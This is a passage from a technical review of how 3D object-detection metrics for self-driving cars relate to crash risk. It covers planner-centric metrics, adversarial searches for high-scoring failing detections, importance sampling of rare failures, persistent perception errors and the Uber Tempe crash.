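| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two displacement metrics are planner-centric, meaning they measure how much a detector's mistakes change a planner's output. The planner runs once on the true objects and once on the perceived ones, and the metric is the distance between the two planned paths, either averaged over all points or taken at the last one. Here these metrics predicted driving less well than a comparison of boxes did, even though they take the planner into account.

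A version of average precision that gives more weight to nearby objects predicted collisions best, with a correlation of 0.955. However, it predicted the driving score less well than ordinary average precision did. Schreier and colleagues explain that it favours cautious cars, which complete less of the route.

The evidence for the general finding is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the metrics. If the 16 points were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.75 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.91, and about 0.44 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.77. Both intervals are above zero, but they overlap. The real intervals are probably wider, because the detectors came in pairs with the same design.

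Two features of the study may also have raised the correlations. The half-trained copies widened the range of quality, which makes a trend easier to see. The detection scores also came from the same drives as the collision counts, whereas a developer normally scores a detector on recorded data and has to assume the result carries over to other roads. Schreier and colleagues add that a different planner might rely on different details of the object list.

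### What a correlation leaves open

The study is consistent with the attacks. Three detectors could score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 in every drive and lead to a crash in 2%, 5% and 10% of drives, respectively. Score and crash rate would then be perfectly correlated, and a developer would be right to pick the first detector. But that detector would still score 0.98 in the drives that end in a crash, the same as in its safe drives. A perfect correlation across detectors therefore doesn't limit how high an object list can score when it leads to a crash.

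Rare failures also hardly affect an average. Suppose a detector averages an NDS of 0.88, but once in 10,000 drives it produces Five AI's left-turn list, which scored 0.98 and caused a crash. That list would raise the detector's average by 0.00001.

A correlation describes the lists that detectors usually produce. The Five AI search tries thousands of lists to find one that breaks the usual pattern, so even a strong correlation is little help in predicting whether the search will succeed. To rule out such failures, a metric would have to be low for every list that makes the car crash, including lists that no detector in the study produced.

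### Comparing plans instead of boxes

The best-known planner-centric metric is the planning KL-divergence, or PKL. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) trained a neural network to predict where a human driver would go, given a map and the objects detected over the past 2 seconds. The network outputs a probability grid for every quarter of a second over about the next 4 seconds. Each grid covers 77 by 77 metres around the car and gives the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre-wide cell.

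The network runs once with the true objects, which gives a distribution P for each future moment, and once with the detector's objects, which gives Q. The metric is

PKL = Σ D(P‖Q), summed over the future moments

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x)/Q(x)], summed over the cells x

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical, so perfect detection gives a PKL of zero, and higher values are worse.

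Suppose there are only two cells, one short of a stopped car and one beyond the point where the ego vehicle should have braked. Given the true objects, the network assigns the cells probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector misplaces the car slightly and the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04. If the detector misses the car and they become 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. Missing a car behind the ego vehicle would probably barely change the probabilities, so the divergence would be close to zero.

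Philion and colleagues trained the network on 1.2 million trajectories of vehicles in nuScenes. The position it predicted as most likely was off by 1.27 metres on average, and they claim only that it plans well enough to reflect which objects matter. To test this, they removed five vehicles from each scene. Which five they removed had little effect on NDS, but PKL became worse when the missing vehicles were closer or faster. They also generated scenes in which PKL and the standard metrics ranked mistakes differently, and people agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time. That supports PKL as a model of human judgement, but the experiment did not involve any crashes.

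Guo, Caesar and colleagues then computed PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge (*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, 2020). The rank correlation between PKL and mean average precision was 0.93 across all entries, but only 0.47 among those with a mean average precision above 0.45. Both metrics separate poor detectors from good ones, but they often rank good detectors differently, and those are the ones a developer has to choose between.

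PKL also depends on how difficult the driving is. At intersections, it became worse for all three detectors that Guo and colleagues examined closely, although their average precision hardly changed. At night, the mean average precision of Noah, a lidar-based detector, fell from 0.65 to 0.39, but its median PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because emptier roads make planning easier. A good PKL can therefore result from easy driving conditions as well as from accurate detection.

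The PKL results were mostly reported as medians to limit the influence of outliers, which can be very large. A ring of five phantom cars 3 metres from the ego vehicle gives a PKL of 199, against a median of less than 1 for the Noah detector's real output. A median is reasonable for comparing detectors, but in a search for rare crashes it hides the values of most interest.

*USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) cites the study by Schreier and colleagues as a reason to doubt planner-centric metrics such as PKL. That study is only indirect evidence against PKL, because it tested displacement, which measures how far a single planned path moves, while PKL compares whole distributions.

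### The cost of a changed plan

A more basic problem is that neither PKL nor displacement distinguishes a dangerous change of plan from a harmless one. In the two-cell example, a phantom car that makes the network predict braking on an empty road gives a divergence of 1.76. The missed car gives the same value, even though it causes a collision rather than unnecessary braking.

*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) describes several cases in which the change in a car's plan is a poor measure of how serious a perception error is. A car might make a long detour around a phantom traffic cone and do little harm, or move only slightly to one side and hit a real cone. Phantom cones on both sides can also leave the path unchanged but greatly raise its estimated risk, so that a small additional error could change the planner's decision.

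Their metric, called TIP after the title of the paper, uses the planner's own estimate of what each action is worth. Let U(s, a) be the value of taking action a in scene s, a* the best action given the true scene, and E the average over whatever uncertainty the perception system reports. For each alternative action a, the metric computes how much the perception error changes the planner's preference for a* over a:

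Δξ(a) = [E_perceived U(s, a*) − E_perceived U(s, a)] − [E_true U(s, a*) − E_true U(s, a)]

The TIP score is the lowest of these values. It is zero if the error never weakens the case for the right action, and negative otherwise.

In one of their examples, a car 2 metres wide drives along a road 6 metres wide. A cone stands between 2 and 3 metres to one side of the car's centreline, but the detector places it within 1 metre, in the car's path. Hitting the cone has a cost of 10, and an emergency stop has a cost of 5. Driving on therefore has a cost of 0 in the true scene, 5 less than stopping, but 10 in the perceived scene, 5 more than stopping. The error shifts the preference between the two actions by 10, and the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

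Because TIP uses the planner's values, it can also identify errors that don't change the outcome. Li and Yang simulated a car that travels at 14 m/s and, for comfort, never brakes harder than 4 m/s², so it needs about 30 metres to stop. PKL penalises a missed obstacle more the closer it is, but TIP penalises one at 30 metres most. The car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even with perfect detection, so the miss caused the collision only at 30 metres.

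Li and Yang asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of scenes on which TIP and another metric disagreed. The drivers sided with TIP over NDS in 82% of cases and over PKL in 61%. Like Philion and colleagues, Li and Yang measured agreement with people's opinions, not with crash rates.

Li and Yang also warn against comparing scores computed with different planners, because the metric depends on the planner. The metric needs access to the planner's values, so it wouldn't work on a black box. IDM calculates an acceleration directly and doesn't compare the values of different actions. Eiras and colleagues' constrained optimiser does minimise a cost, but it forbids collisions instead of giving them a finite cost, and Li and Yang's method requires finite values. A tester would have to choose a penalty for collisions, and the score would depend on that choice.

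Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, proposed a simpler way to use the planner. They weight each object by how steeply a planning cost changes with the information about that object, so errors on objects that barely affect the plan receive little weight. Li and Yang object that a slope describes only what happens close to the current input. This matters most where a planner switches between two decisions. If one metre determines whether a car turning left waits or goes, the slope can be almost flat on both sides of the switch, and the oncoming vehicle would receive a low weight just before it changed the decision.

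### Covering the near side

Liao and colleagues wanted a metric that reflects safety but doesn't need a planner. Their Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC) turn the requirement that a box fully cover an object and be no further away into a score, by multiplying two numbers:

- Coverage: the share of the true box's outline, in the camera's view, that the detected box covers.
- Distance ratio: for the nearest, leftmost and rightmost corners seen from above, the true distance divided by the detected distance, with a maximum of 1. The metric takes the geometric mean of the three ratios.

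Suppose a car is 10 metres directly ahead and the detector places it half a metre too far away. The distance ratio is about 10/10.5 = 0.95. The box also looks smaller from further away, so it covers only about 0.95², or 91%, of the true outline. The score is about 0.86. If the detector places the car half a metre too near, the score is 1. NDS would give both errors the same score.

USC applies only to boxes that match a real object, so it can't account for missed objects. Liao and colleagues therefore average it with NDS:

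USC-NDS = (NDS + mean USC) / 2

The metrics were tested in a simulated car park, where a car drove itself to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed its path. The car braked fully whenever it detected an object within braking range. Each of 12 camera-based detectors was run 100 times. The correlation between the detectors' scores and their collision rates was 0.70 for mean average precision, 0.81 for both NDS and mean USC, and 0.93 for the combined score.

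USC alone was therefore no better than NDS, and the improvement came from combining them. Liao and colleagues explain that USC captures cases where the detector finds the pedestrian but misplaces the box, while NDS also reflects cases where it misses the pedestrian entirely.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Ten of the 12 detectors were retrained versions of one of the other two, so they probably made similar mistakes. Even if all 12 were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.43 to 0.94 for NDS and 0.75 to 0.98 for the combined score. The scenario also favors the metric, because the car only ever brakes as hard as it can, so boxes that are too near do little harm. In faster traffic, such boxes could cause dangerous braking.

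In their 2026 extension, Liao and colleagues repeat the same four correlations without a new collision test. They also score more detectors and find that BEVFusion, the detector in the Five AI study, does worse on USC than its strong NDS results suggest. They acknowledge that USC can't distinguish between boxes that meet its requirements, so a box of the right size and one twice as long can both score 1.

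Their alternative is a measure of overlap called EC-IoU, which they also use as a training objective. It weights each point of the true box by (D/d)^α, where D is the distance from the ego vehicle to the centre of the object and d is the distance to that point. With α = 2, the near edge of a 4.5-metre-long car whose centre is 10 metres ahead has about 2.5 times the weight of the far edge. A predicted box that extends too far towards the ego vehicle still loses some of its score, but less than one that leaves the near edge uncovered.

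### Errors in metres per second

The braking calculation for a stopped car comes from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which converts each error into the effort needed to deal with it. Its three metrics are in physical units, so an engineer can compare them with what a car can do:

- Maximum Deceleration Rate, for a missed object: the hardest braking that would have been necessary at any time during the miss.
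- False Speed Reduction, for a phantom object: the average braking it would call for, multiplied by how long it lasts.
- Lateral Evasion Acceleration, for both: the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear.

For steering, the required acceleration is 2Δy/T², where Δy is the sideways distance the car must move and T is the time to collision minus a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For two cars 1.8 metres wide, one directly ahead of the other, and a safety margin of half a metre, Δy is 2.3 metres. If the collision is 2 seconds away, the car needs 1.6 m/s², which is a firm but ordinary lane change. If it is 1 second away, the car needs 9.4 m/s², well over the paper's rollover limit of 5 m/s².

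These metrics can change the ranking of detectors. On nuScenes, the detector CenterPoint produced 40,172 phantom cars, and a system built on the tracker AB3DMOT produced 36,239. But AB3DMOT's phantoms required more braking, with a total speed reduction of 60,242 m/s compared with 39,955 m/s for CenterPoint. BEVFusion had by far the lowest total for phantoms, 4,723 m/s, but the highest for missed cars. Part of this difference may come from using the same confidence threshold for all three systems, even though their confidence values aren't comparable.

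Most of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error, and even the count of those above them overstates the danger. The calculation first checks whether a collision is physically possible, but this check ignores lanes and road boundaries. As a result, about 90% of the missed nuScenes cars with critical braking demands were outside the ego vehicle's path, with median sideways distances of more than 20 metres. A stricter check, which assumes that vehicles keep moving as they are, kept only 2% of the missed objects, but it could overlook a collision that begins with a sudden manoeuvre. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* therefore recommends using the scores to find cases worth examining, not to replace closed-loop tests.

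### Rescoring the left-turn crash

Five AI's left-turn list is the hardest case for any of these metrics. It has one miss in 390 detections and about 50 boxes misplaced by roughly half a metre and 20 degrees. Sadeghi and colleagues report totals but not the position of each box, so the list's scores on other metrics can only be estimated.

USC would give low scores to some of the 50 boxes, but averaging would hide most of the effect. Even if all 50 scored only 0.5 and the other 339 scored 1, the mean would be 0.94. Averaging that with an NDS of 0.98 gives a combined score of 0.96.

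The effort-based metrics would detect even less, because they treat any box within 2 metres of the true position as correct, which probably includes nearly all of the misplaced boxes. The single miss might not count as an error either, since the metrics are calculated from the tracker's output and a tracker can easily fill a one-frame gap.

Ordinary average precision with a strict overlap requirement might do better. Schreier and colleagues count a box as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least 70%. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, a sideways shift of half a metre reduces the overlap to 57%, so the box counts as both a miss and a false alarm. If all 50 boxes failed this way, precision and recall would both fall to about 0.87. Weighting by distance would lower the score further, because the errors are concentrated near the ego vehicle. The score might then be low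 enough to attract attention, although this rule would also penalize a real detector's small errors more.

PKL could respond strongly or not at all. Its network isn't the planner that crashed, so it might brake where Five AI's planner turned. The network also isn't given directions, so, as Guo and colleagues point out, it may have no basis for choosing between left and right at an intersection. If the car's own planner replaced the network, PKL should detect any large change of plan, and TIP should detect a weaker preference for waiting. These changes would appear only in the frames around the decision, so the drive would have to be scored by its worst moment instead of its average.

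The lane-following list should be much easier to catch. It is missing 31% of its detections, and the ego vehicle hits the car in front of it. PKL and the effort-based metrics weight such misses heavily, and even the list's NDS was only 0.81.

### Putting a new metric into the old search

These estimates apply to errors that the search chose because NDS hardly penalises them. With a different metric m, the search would choose different errors but otherwise work the same way. With PKL as the metric, scoring 4,000 proposals for a 20-second drive at ten frames per second would take about 800,000 runs of the planning network, which is slow but feasible.

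In the Five AI experiments, changing the measure that the search optimised changed the errors it found, but the car crashed every time. When Sadeghi and colleagues switched from NDS to NDS-t in the lane-following scenario, the search replaced many of the misses with misplaced boxes. When they instead maximised the likelihood under their perception error model, the search left 145 misses and almost no position error.

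The newer metrics have gaps of their own that a search could use:

- With a 70% overlap requirement, a detector can place a 4.5-metre car up to 79 centimetres too far away, and the box still counts as correct.
- With the effort-based metrics, a stopped car can be 1.9 metres too far away for the whole approach without receiving a score, which uses up almost all of a 2-metre stopping margin.
- With USC, a series of boxes that are all too near can still mislead the tracker about a car's speed.
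- With PKL, the search can look for lists to which the metric's network responds correctly and the car's own planner does not.

Sadeghi and colleagues ran their search only on NDS, NDS-t and the likelihood, so their results don't show how high a failing list could score on any of these.

Some gap between perception scores and safe driving is to be expected, because different planners crash on different lists. A score can guarantee safety only if every list that makes the car crash scores below it. Suppose planner A crashes on one list and handles another, while planner B does the reverse. A metric that works for both must give both lists a low score. With each additional planner, more lists must score low, until only nearly perfect perception passes. Requiring every box to meet USC's requirements, instead of requiring a high average, comes close to such a rule. But PGD, one of the camera-based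 detectors that Liao and colleagues tested, had a mean USC of only 0.75. This means that, on average over the object classes, at least a quarter of its matched boxes failed the requirements, and presumably most of those failures were harmless.

A metric can avoid the gap completely if it measures the outcome for one planner. If m is the smallest distance to another vehicle when that planner drives with the perceived list, no crash can have a high score. A slightly weaker measure, how far perception errors move the ego vehicle, can also work. Suppose the ego vehicle stays at least 1 metre from everything when perception is perfect. If the errors never move it more than 80 centimetres from where it would have been at that moment, it can't hit anything, provided that the other vehicles move as before and its heading hardly changes. This guarantee depends on the largest deviation over a complete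 drive. Schreier and colleagues tested the average displacement of separate plans, which doesn't provide it.

However, such a score is no longer a general measure of perception. It applies to one planner in one scenario, and the developer has to recompute it whenever the planner changes. Computing it also requires simulating the drive, the slow step that perception metrics are meant to avoid.

Still, a metric can be useful without excluding every failure. Developers mostly use metrics to choose between detectors and to find mistakes worth fixing, and a metric that misses fewer dangerous errors is better for both. A stricter metric may also force the search towards less natural errors. In the lane-following scenario, the log-likelihood of the errors was 2.30 for the initial crude failure, 1.80 after the search maximised NDS, and −1.25 after it maximised NDS-t.

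Replacing one metric with another can catch some failing lists but let different ones through, whereas requiring a minimum score on several metrics can only reduce the number that pass. Scoring the worst few seconds of a drive instead of the average would also help, because averaging hides the left-turn errors. Both changes would also reject more perception output that is harmless. The effort-based study gives an idea of how much, since it looked for the worst moment of each miss, and about nine in ten of the missed cars it rated as critical weren't in the ego vehicle's path.

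## How likely are these errors on the road?

No general perception metric excludes every failing list, so the practical importance of the Five AI result depends on how often a real detector would produce one. The study's evidence on this seems to conflict. The constructed errors are likely under the perception error model, but small random changes to them usually prevent the crash.

### A high rank under the error model

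Sadeghi and colleagues used their perception error model, which imitates the detector BEVFusion, to calculate how likely each attack is. They did the same for BEVFusion's real outputs on recordings they had not used to train the model. The attacks ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those outputs, so under the model they are more likely than at least 95% of what BEVFusion really produces.

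The team also ran the search with likelihood as its target, in place of a perception score. These are the log-likelihoods of the failing lists, where higher means likelier:

| Scenario | Crude deletion | Search for NDS | Search for NDS-t | Search for likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 2.30 | 1.80 | −1.25 | 2.73 |
| Overtake-follow | 2.14 | 2.13 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| Overtake | 2.49 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 2.51 |
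| Right turn | 1.66 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 1.72 |
| Left turn | 2.67 | 2.27 | 1.83 | 2.68 |

The lists in the last column reached the 99th percentile in every scenario except the right turn, and their NDS was still between 0.84 and 0.97. The study gives a percentile range for the other attacks as a group, so it is unclear whether the lowest value, −1.25, falls within that range.

Raising the perception score mostly made the errors less likely. The most likely failing lists are close to the crude deletions that the search started from. In the left turn, for example, the most likely list misses a car 47 times and places every other box almost exactly. Another list for the same scenario has a single miss and an NDS of 0.98, but is less likely under the model.

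Errors can also have a high percentile without being typical. Suppose a detector finds 90% of cars, and its position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres in each direction. The most likely position error is then zero, although the detector almost never places a box exactly right. A list of detections with 48 misses in 378 chances and exact positions for the other boxes has an average log-likelihood of 0.82 under this model. The detector's own output averages about 0.02, because ordinary position errors lower the likelihood of nearly every box.

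The Five AI model uses a different distribution with heavier tails, but the same reasoning applies if its most likely position error is near zero. The attacks leave most boxes exactly right, which raises both their likelihood and their NDS. The attacks' rank may therefore reflect unusually accurate boxes more than a plausible pattern of mistakes.

### Small changes that prevent the crash

To find out how much an attack depends on its exact errors, Sadeghi and colleagues disturbed it by randomly switching some detections to misses and some misses to detections, and by adding noise to the positions. A single number, the strength of the disturbance, set both the probability of a switch and the size of the noise. They tried ten random disturbances at each strength and averaged the results over all scenarios.

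As the strength increased, the share of drives that ended in a crash fell quickly, while the perception scores fell more slowly. Many lists close to an attack therefore have similar scores but cause no crash. The team concludes that the attacks are relatively isolated.

One possible explanation is the tracker. Suppose a crash requires the detector to miss a car in 20 frames in a row, and a single detection would put the car back on the planner's list early enough to prevent the crash. If each miss has a 5% chance of becoming a detection, the chance that all 20 frames remain misses is only 36%. At 10%, it falls to 12%. Switching 5% of the detections elsewhere to misses lowers the NDS by only about 0.03, and switching 10% lowers it by about 0.06.

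The search probably makes the attacks look more isolated than failures in general. It raises the score while the self-driving car still crashes, so it tends to finish near the edge of the failing region, where many similar lists are safe. A list that omits the other car for the whole drive would still cause a crash under much more disturbance, but it would score lower. The test also disturbs each frame separately, whereas a real detector that misses a car in one frame often misses it in the next too.

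### Why a likely error can still be improbable

The two findings are compatible because the likelihood of a continuous quantity, such as a position error, is a density (probability per unit of area or volume) rather than a probability. In the example with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the density at zero error is about 4 per square metre, so the probability that the error falls within a given square centimetre around zero is about 0.0004. A failing list can have a high density and still contribute almost nothing to the crash rate if the region of failing lists around it is tiny.

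With many parameters, even a region that looks fairly wide in each of them can be tiny overall. Suppose a crash depends on ten parameters, each spread evenly over its plausible range, and all ten must fall within a particular 1% of that range. The probability is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If the density in that region were a hundred times the average, the probability would still be 10⁻¹⁸. A complete drive has far more than ten parameters. The left-turn scenario has 390 chances to detect a car, each with two position errors, a heading error and a switch for whether the car is missed, or about 1,560 values. Most of these values may not affect the crash, which would make the failing region larger, but nobody has measured how many do.

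The number of failing regions is also unknown. Dividing each of the ten ranges into 100 equal parts gives 10²⁰ cells of equal probability. If only one cell fails, the crash probability is 10⁻²⁰. If 10¹⁴ cells fail, it is one in a million, and if 10¹⁸ fail, it is one in a hundred. Finding one failing cell proves that the probability is above zero, but gives almost no evidence about which of these cases is true.

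Sadeghi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own attacks. They cannot easily show whether the total probability of high-scoring failures exceeds a given safety limit. Calculating it would require adding up the model's density over every list that scores highly and causes a crash, which they say is impossible in practice.

The 100 safe drives from tuning the system can rule out only crash rates above roughly 3%, at 95% confidence. Even this bound is optimistic, because the team chose the system's settings to pass the test. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million safe drives.

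In the truck study by Warner and colleagues, too, random noise never made the commercial planner crash, yet their generative model found collisions with noise about as likely as in those safe runs. The comparison somewhat overstates how likely the failures are, because a run that ends in a collision is shorter and so multiplies fewer probabilities. The probability of a crash also depends heavily on the planner, since the same noise made IDM crash in 40.1% of random simulations.

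Of the nine collisions from the generative model, Warner and colleagues classify four as unavoidable, because at some point the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could. They attribute the other five to the planner. They don't convert these results into a probability of a crash on the road.

### Estimating rare failures

Random simulation is hopeless for very rare failures. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that finds an obstacle in 99% of images, at 20 images per second, in a car that crashes only if the detector misses the obstacle for a full second. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is

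0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

A tester would expect to run 10⁴⁰ simulations before seeing one crash. Even for a failure with a probability of one in a million, estimating that probability to within 1% takes about 10¹⁰ random simulations.

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Instead of drawing errors from the real distribution p, the tester draws them from a proposal distribution q that causes more crashes. Each run τ that ends in a crash then counts as p(τ)/q(τ) crashes instead of one:

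estimated probability = (1/N) × Σ p(τ)/q(τ), summed over the runs that crash

where N is the total number of runs.

Suppose a crash takes only three misses in a row and the real miss rate is 1%, so the true crash probability is one in a million. The tester simulates a detector that misses half the time, and about one run in eight, or 125 in 1,000, now ends in a crash. Because the simulation made each miss 50 times too common, the tester gives each crash a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. The estimate is then 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or one in a million. Simulation at the real miss rate would have needed about a million runs to produce a single crash.

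The choice of proposal becomes critical for longer sequences. Innes and Ramamoorthy tested an automatic brake in the CARLA simulator. The test car follows another at 70 km/h from 15 metres behind, and the car in front stops abruptly. The test car brakes hard whenever its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. The run lasts 5 seconds, or 100 detector decisions, and counts as a crash if the distance between the cars falls below 2 metres.

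Their method learns a proposal in ten stages of 100 simulations each:

1. Simulate the drive with the current proposal and rank the runs by how close the cars came.
2. Keep the most dangerous few runs, even if none of them crashed.
3. Adjust the proposal to make such runs more common, giving more weight to those that the real detector would be likelier to produce.
4. Repeat with the new proposal, so that the standard for a dangerous run moves step by step towards a crash.

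The weights can differ so much that the least likely runs have almost no influence, which can stop the learning before it reaches a crash. To prevent this, Innes and Ramamoorthy raise the weights to the power of 0.1 during training, which brings them closer together. The final estimate uses the full weights.

The proposal sets the detection rate according to a single fact, the distance to the car in front. Where a miss would be harmless, it learned to detect the car about as often as the real detector does, in 98% to 99.9% of frames. Closer to the point where failing to brake would cause a crash, it lowered the rate. They compared it with random simulation and with a simple proposal that misses half of all frames regardless of distance:

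| Method | Crashes / runs | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 0 / 10,000 | 0 |
| Missing half of all frames | 77 / 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Missing half of all frames | 748 / 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned proposal | 52 / 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A high crash rate in a search does not show how probable the crashes are. The simple proposal caused the most crashes, but its estimate was too low by an enormous factor. It adds many misses at distances where they make no difference, and each one reduces the weight of the run, so almost all its crashes are extremely unlikely. With enough runs it would find the likelier crashes and reach the right answer, and its estimate did rise when the number of runs increased.

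The learned proposal's estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ over ten repetitions, about three-quarters of the estimate. Two other ways of ranking the runs gave estimates of 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the order of magnitude looks stable. There is no independent value to compare these with, because random simulation would take too long to produce one.

Many separate failures can contribute to the total. A typical crash from the learned proposal had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ under the error model, so it would take several thousand different error patterns of that probability to add up to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

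Innes and Ramamoorthy could do this calculation because their detector's output at each moment was only "detected" or "not detected", and a single distance largely determined which misses mattered. The Five AI attacks also involve the positions and headings of several cars, and nobody has published a similar estimate for them.

Statistical methods can limit the sampling error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bounds hold for a finite number of samples. These bounds apply to the failure probability under the model and don't measure how well the model matches the real detector.

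### Misses that last

The most important part of the error model is how it treats time. Innes and Ramamoorthy calculate the probability of a run by multiplying the probabilities of its frames. Each frame's probability depends on things like the obstacle's position and how much of it is hidden, so an obstacle that stays half hidden is harder to detect throughout. The model effectively redraws everything else that affects the detector 20 times a second.

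Real causes of misses often last much longer than a twentieth of a second. A truck with an unusual shape keeps that shape, and a low sun stays in the camera's view. Suppose the detector still misses 1% of frames overall, but one approach in 1,000 involves an obstacle that it misses 90% of the time. The probability of 20 misses in a row is then at least

0.001 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.00012

This is about one in 8,000, compared with 10⁻⁴⁰ when all misses are independent. The detector's average accuracy is the same in both cases.

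Long misses occur in recorded data. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* includes a case from the Argoverse 2 dataset in which BEVFusion had no matching box for a car in the ego vehicle's lane for about 16 seconds. In that study, BEVFusion's recall for cars on the dataset was 0.56, so it missed 44% of true boxes, including many that were far away or partly hidden. At ten frames per second, 16 seconds is 160 frames. If each frame had an independent 44% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all of them would be about 10⁻⁵⁷. A dataset with several thousand missed cars should never contain such a case, so the misses can't be independent.

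The study matched boxes only within 2 metres, so some of these misses may have been misplaced boxes. Either way, the case is strong evidence that errors persist. The braking needed to avoid the car reached only 2.4 m/s², and both vehicles then slowed to a stop.

Phantoms can persist too. In a nuScenes recording, the lidar-based system built on AB3DMOT reported a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. Neither the Five AI model nor the one by Innes and Ramamoorthy can produce phantoms.

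In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues tested how much the persistence of errors affects driving. They connected Baidu's Apollo driving system to a simulator and replaced its perception with the true objects plus artificial errors. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light. They generated the errors with a Markov chain that had two states, detected and missed, in which the next state depends on the current one. They could then vary the share of frames with a detection separately from the length of the gaps between detections.

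Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions until the rate reached about 75%, and further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate as long as each gap was short. The team designed these errors by hand, so the experiment shows how the car responds to long gaps but not how often a real detector produces them.

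In a chain of this kind, long gaps become much more likely when misses persist. If a detector misses 1% of frames, but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of missing every frame in a given run of 20 is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.0014.

The same problem affects the likelihoods in the Five AI study. Sadeghi and colleagues trained their model on separate frames, so it gives a box that drifts smoothly to one side the same likelihood as a box with the same errors in a random order, although the smooth drift may be far more natural for a detector and more misleading for a tracker. The model also treats each object independently, so it cannot represent rain that affects every car in the scene at once. EMPERROR models objects together, but it still treats frames separately.

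Because of these omissions, the two kinds of attack probably differ in how likely they are on the road. Detectors are known to miss a single car for two or three seconds, and this can leave the NDS close to 1 in a busy scene. The left-turn attack would require a much more specific coincidence, since it combines a single miss with a sequence of carefully placed boxes. Persistence could make even that attack more likely if a detector's position errors happened to drift in the right direction, but no one has measured how often they do.

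*The missing link*, a 2021 proposal for arguing that a perception component is safe, addresses this gap between frames and sequences. In one of its examples, also a left turn, repeated position errors lead to a wrong speed estimate for an oncoming vehicle, and the car turns when it should wait. The proposal uses a separate formula to derive the rate of harmful sequences from the error rates of single frames, and the formula can change with conditions such as rain or snow. An engineer who assumes that errors are independent in all conditions would underestimate the danger when bad weather disturbs many frames in a row.

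Fitting such formulas takes a lot of data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes this point about reliable perception components in general and recommends stating the uncertainty in the estimated failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a harmful sequence occurs in fewer than one in a million approaches, an engineer would need about 3 million independent approaches without one, but the nuScenes dataset has only 1,000 scenes.

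### Crashes and recalls

Official reports describe several collisions in which an automated car detected an object but misclassified it, lost track of its position or mispredicted its movement. These errors arose without anyone constructing them. The reports give no perception scores, so we cannot tell whether any of the object lists would have scored as highly as Five AI's.

The most detailed record concerns the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

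| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
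| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and had to predict its path without knowing how it had moved. It never classified the pedestrian as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash, but the software did not recognise that the pedestrian was walking into the car's path.

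When the radar first detected the pedestrian, the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) and was roughly 110 metres away. Steady braking at about 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the collision required braking harder than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

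NDS would have penalised these errors somewhat. It computes average precision separately for each class, so a pedestrian labelled as a vehicle counts as both a miss and a false alarm. But the errors involved one person for a few seconds, so a longer recording with many other objects could still have scored well.

Piazzoni and colleagues imitated this failure in their simulator. They gave the planner the correct position of a crossing pedestrian in every frame, but sometimes made the software treat the pedestrian as a new object. Safety declined as this happened more often. When the probability of this error approached one half, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake, even though every position it received was correct.

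Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. One crash is not enough to estimate a rate, and the same perception error may have occurred on other trips without causing harm. Still, a test fleet drove enough trips to encounter a dangerous sequence of perception errors. A model that treats errors as independent can easily make a long failure so improbable that no fleet would ever encounter one.

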